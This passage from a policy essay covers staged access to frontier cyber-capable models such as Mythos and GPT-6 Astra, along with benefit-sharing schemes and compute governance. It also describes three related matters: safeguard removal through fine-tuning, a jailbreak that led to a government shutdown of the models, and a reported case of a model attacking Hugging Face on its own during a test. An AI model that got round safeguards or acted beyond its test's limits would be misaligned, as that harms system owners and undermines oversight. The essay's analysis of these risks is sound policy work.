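OpenAI applied something like this test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. But when developers repeat this kind of comparison for each new release, they can miss how much the risk has grown in total. If every release adds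 10 per cent to the existing risk, each one looks harmless, but ten in a row multiply the risk by about 2.6.

Filtering a model's training data is a partial answer to the problem of removable safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts that could help with biological weapons before training a model. The model largely resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and its other abilities didn't suffer, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. Filtering would be harder for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and modify software, which also makes it useful to programmers.

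The six questions are still useful, but the answers have changed. The reassuring judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, and in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically. Mythos Preview overturned that judgement. By June 2026, the first organisations with access to it had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Publishing the model's weights before anyone had repaired those flaws would have added a great deal to what hackers could already do.

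Keeping the weights secret gives defenders only a head start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* considers Chinese models unlikely to match Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the near term, but adds that they reportedly have most of the abilities of Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos with stronger safeguards.

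### Who got access to Mythos and Astra?

Anthropic used the head start to bring in defenders in stages. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the other members also built or maintained critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

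Most of the partners were American, and Europeans objected within weeks. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Only banks with access could see where their systems were weak. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* explains that this mattered especially to European banks because many of their systems are decades old.

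The White House, by contrast, opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied the shortage, saying in a statement that "compute is not a constraint".

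*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 12 May and still had no access to the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office. Members of the European Parliament concluded that Europe couldn't rely on foreign companies to protect its systems. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested more charitably that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers while keeping the risk of leaks low, and that the AI Office had no track record.

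In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet its security requirements. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the first EU body to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

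Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* names 14 of the countries. India is the only one that isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect is reasonable, but it favours the countries where large software companies have their headquarters. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools. The 200 or so with access in June were at most about one in a thousand of them.

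Ten days after this expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was apparently worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

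Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak posed little marginal risk because it revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It also admitted that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that a closed model is safe.

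More than 100 American and allied security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 30 June it allowed a small group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards. The German Marshall Fund writes that the episode confirmed European worries about depending on American AI and encouraged allies to develop alternatives.

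Access widened again in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger verification programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public versions of its models block most cyber work and approved users face fewer blocks. To test this, the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. The table uses the results that Help Net Security reports.

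| Level of access | Who can get it | What it adds | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Code review and repair of known flaws | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Analysis of malware and of new flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Security testing firms, companies' and governments' own attack testers | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | 34 of 50 |

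A fourth level, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks and is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. The US government helps Anthropic review every applicant, so an electricity company outside the US needs that government's cooperation to get the strongest version.

By the end of November, Anthropic was offering vetted organisations a newer model, Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that American public-sector security teams could also use it through Amazon's cloud service for government.

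OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it declared Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more users through a programme called Daybreak.

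Anthropic and OpenAI now influence which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to the best models. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that laboratories like his shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Published criteria and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would reduce the companies' power without requiring them to release the models more widely.

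Staged access also leaves two problems unsolved. First, finding flaws is now faster than repairing them, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching have become the bottleneck. SecurityWeek reports that the company has begun to fund some of this work. Second, vetting users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, which started inside OpenAI's own test.

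### How could the gains spread while the frontier slows?

Most people who lack AI don't need a model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack power grids. Existing models can already help a pupil with algebra or translate a document for a nurse. If Amodei is roughly right that businesses have taken up only 5 to 10 per cent of AI's value, wider use of these models could bring large gains with little additional danger. The next table compares this approach with other ways of spreading the benefits.

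| Measure | Who pays | Who receives | What is binding | Access it improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap use of existing models | Developers, or governments that buy subscriptions | People with an internet connection | Usually nothing beyond the contract | Use |
| Public computing funds | Taxpayers | Mainly researchers and firms in the same country | The budget, which a later government can cut | Means to build |
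| Windfall clause | Firms with enormous profits | Humanity broadly | A promise by the firms that sign | Share of the gains |
| International benefit sharing | Leading countries and firms | Countries without frontier laboratories | Whatever the parties agree | Use, means to build or share of the gains |
| New Delhi summit commitments | Countries and firms that volunteer | Mainly developing countries | Nothing | Use and means to build |
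| UN panel and dialogue | UN members and other donors | All member states | Nothing | A say in decisions |

Public computing funds mostly help people at home. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, for example, offers smaller companies up to C$300 million towards computing costs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the fund and the national strategy behind it as a way to keep the value of AI discoveries in the country. That is a reasonable aim for Canada, but it does not help Malawi. The sum is less than 0.3 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its stock listing, so it can help firms adapt models but not compete with frontier developers.

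*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits so great that only a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. If the clause took a fifth of yearly profits above 1 per cent of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion), a company that earned $2 trillion would give away $160 billion, about $19 for every person alive. No company has come near such profits, so signing costs a firm almost nothing today, and the promise is easiest to get before anyone knows which firm will win.

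That timing is also a weakness if the clause is paired with a slowdown, because it pays nothing until the breakthrough comes. The clause doesn't bind firms that refuse to sign, and a company that had become richer than most states might find a way out of it. Seger and colleagues, in their work on democratising AI, treat the clause as a middle course in case taxes can't capture enough of a monopoly's profits. A tax would bind every firm in a country, but a government would have little reason to spend the money abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as a starting point for debate, not a complete solution.

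International benefit sharing could provide money, computing power or access to models. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) cites a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which Claire Dennis, Chinasa Okolo and colleagues examined these options and the motives for sharing. The motives affect how long the sharing lasts. A country that shares AI to win allies may stop when the alliance matters less, whereas a treaty could bind the other side to restraint only while it has access.

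*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that developers may refuse to export powerful AI to countries with unsuitable or inconsistent regulation. Helping those countries build competent regulators would therefore widen their access and reduce misuse. The paper also suggests international partnerships to train people, build infrastructure and sometimes develop AI for communities that the market neglects.

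A more ambitious plan is for countries to develop advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project under a treaty, with a mechanism for sharing the benefits fairly among members. This would give smaller states a share of the gains and some say in how AI develops. Not everyone could take part in the work, since the project would choose its staff partly by security checks and might have to restrict participation to prevent misuse. Concentrating the work in one place would also make control of that place extremely valuable.

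The promises governments have actually made are much weaker. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, dozens of countries endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the summit to call for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. That is less than 50 cents for each person in the Global South, and contributions would be voluntary. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Countries without laboratories can at least voice their views in the Dialogue, but neither body can give orders to a company or a government.

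### Could access keep widening if the frontier slowed?

Developers often distil cheap models from expensive ones, so the cheap ones will eventually stop improving if the expensive ones do. That may take some time, though, because better algorithms could keep cutting costs in the meantime. The fall in the price of Mythos is encouraging, but it proves little about whether prices would keep falling if progress slowed, since it happened while the frontier was advancing quickly. A long halt would be a more serious problem for access than a modest slowdown.

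Companies also use revenue and investment to fund free versions and lower prices, and customers may spend less if new models arrive less often. But releasing models less often also saves money. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train. If its developer replaces it after six months, customers have to cover $1 billion a month on top of the running costs, compared with $500 million a month if it lasts a year. The developer could pass some of the saving on to users if its rivals slowed down too. Otherwise, its customers would leave for better models, and it would have less money to fund free versions and lower prices.

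Slowing frontier development would also make staged access work better, because defenders would have more time to fix the flaws that one generation of models exposes before the next exposes more. Once defenders had fixed those flaws, the older generation would be safer to release widely.

Sharing chips is riskier, since a country that receives them to run models for hospitals could use them to join the race to build AGI. The risk depends mainly on how many chips work together. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in Anthropic's June framework, in about a month. A hundred chips would take eight years. Donors could therefore give universities and small firms modest clusters without helping anyone reach the frontier, although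 better algorithms would make these clusters more powerful over time.

Countries that need more computing power could rent it in data centres where inspectors check for large training runs. The owner could cut off anyone who broke the rules, which makes renting safer than giving chips away. But the owner could also cut off customers who had followed the rules, as happened to Glasswing's foreign partners in June. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Countries that depend on rented AI could ask for the same protection in their contracts, with notice, written reasons and an independent appeal. They could also keep an older open-weight model running on their own machines for essential services.
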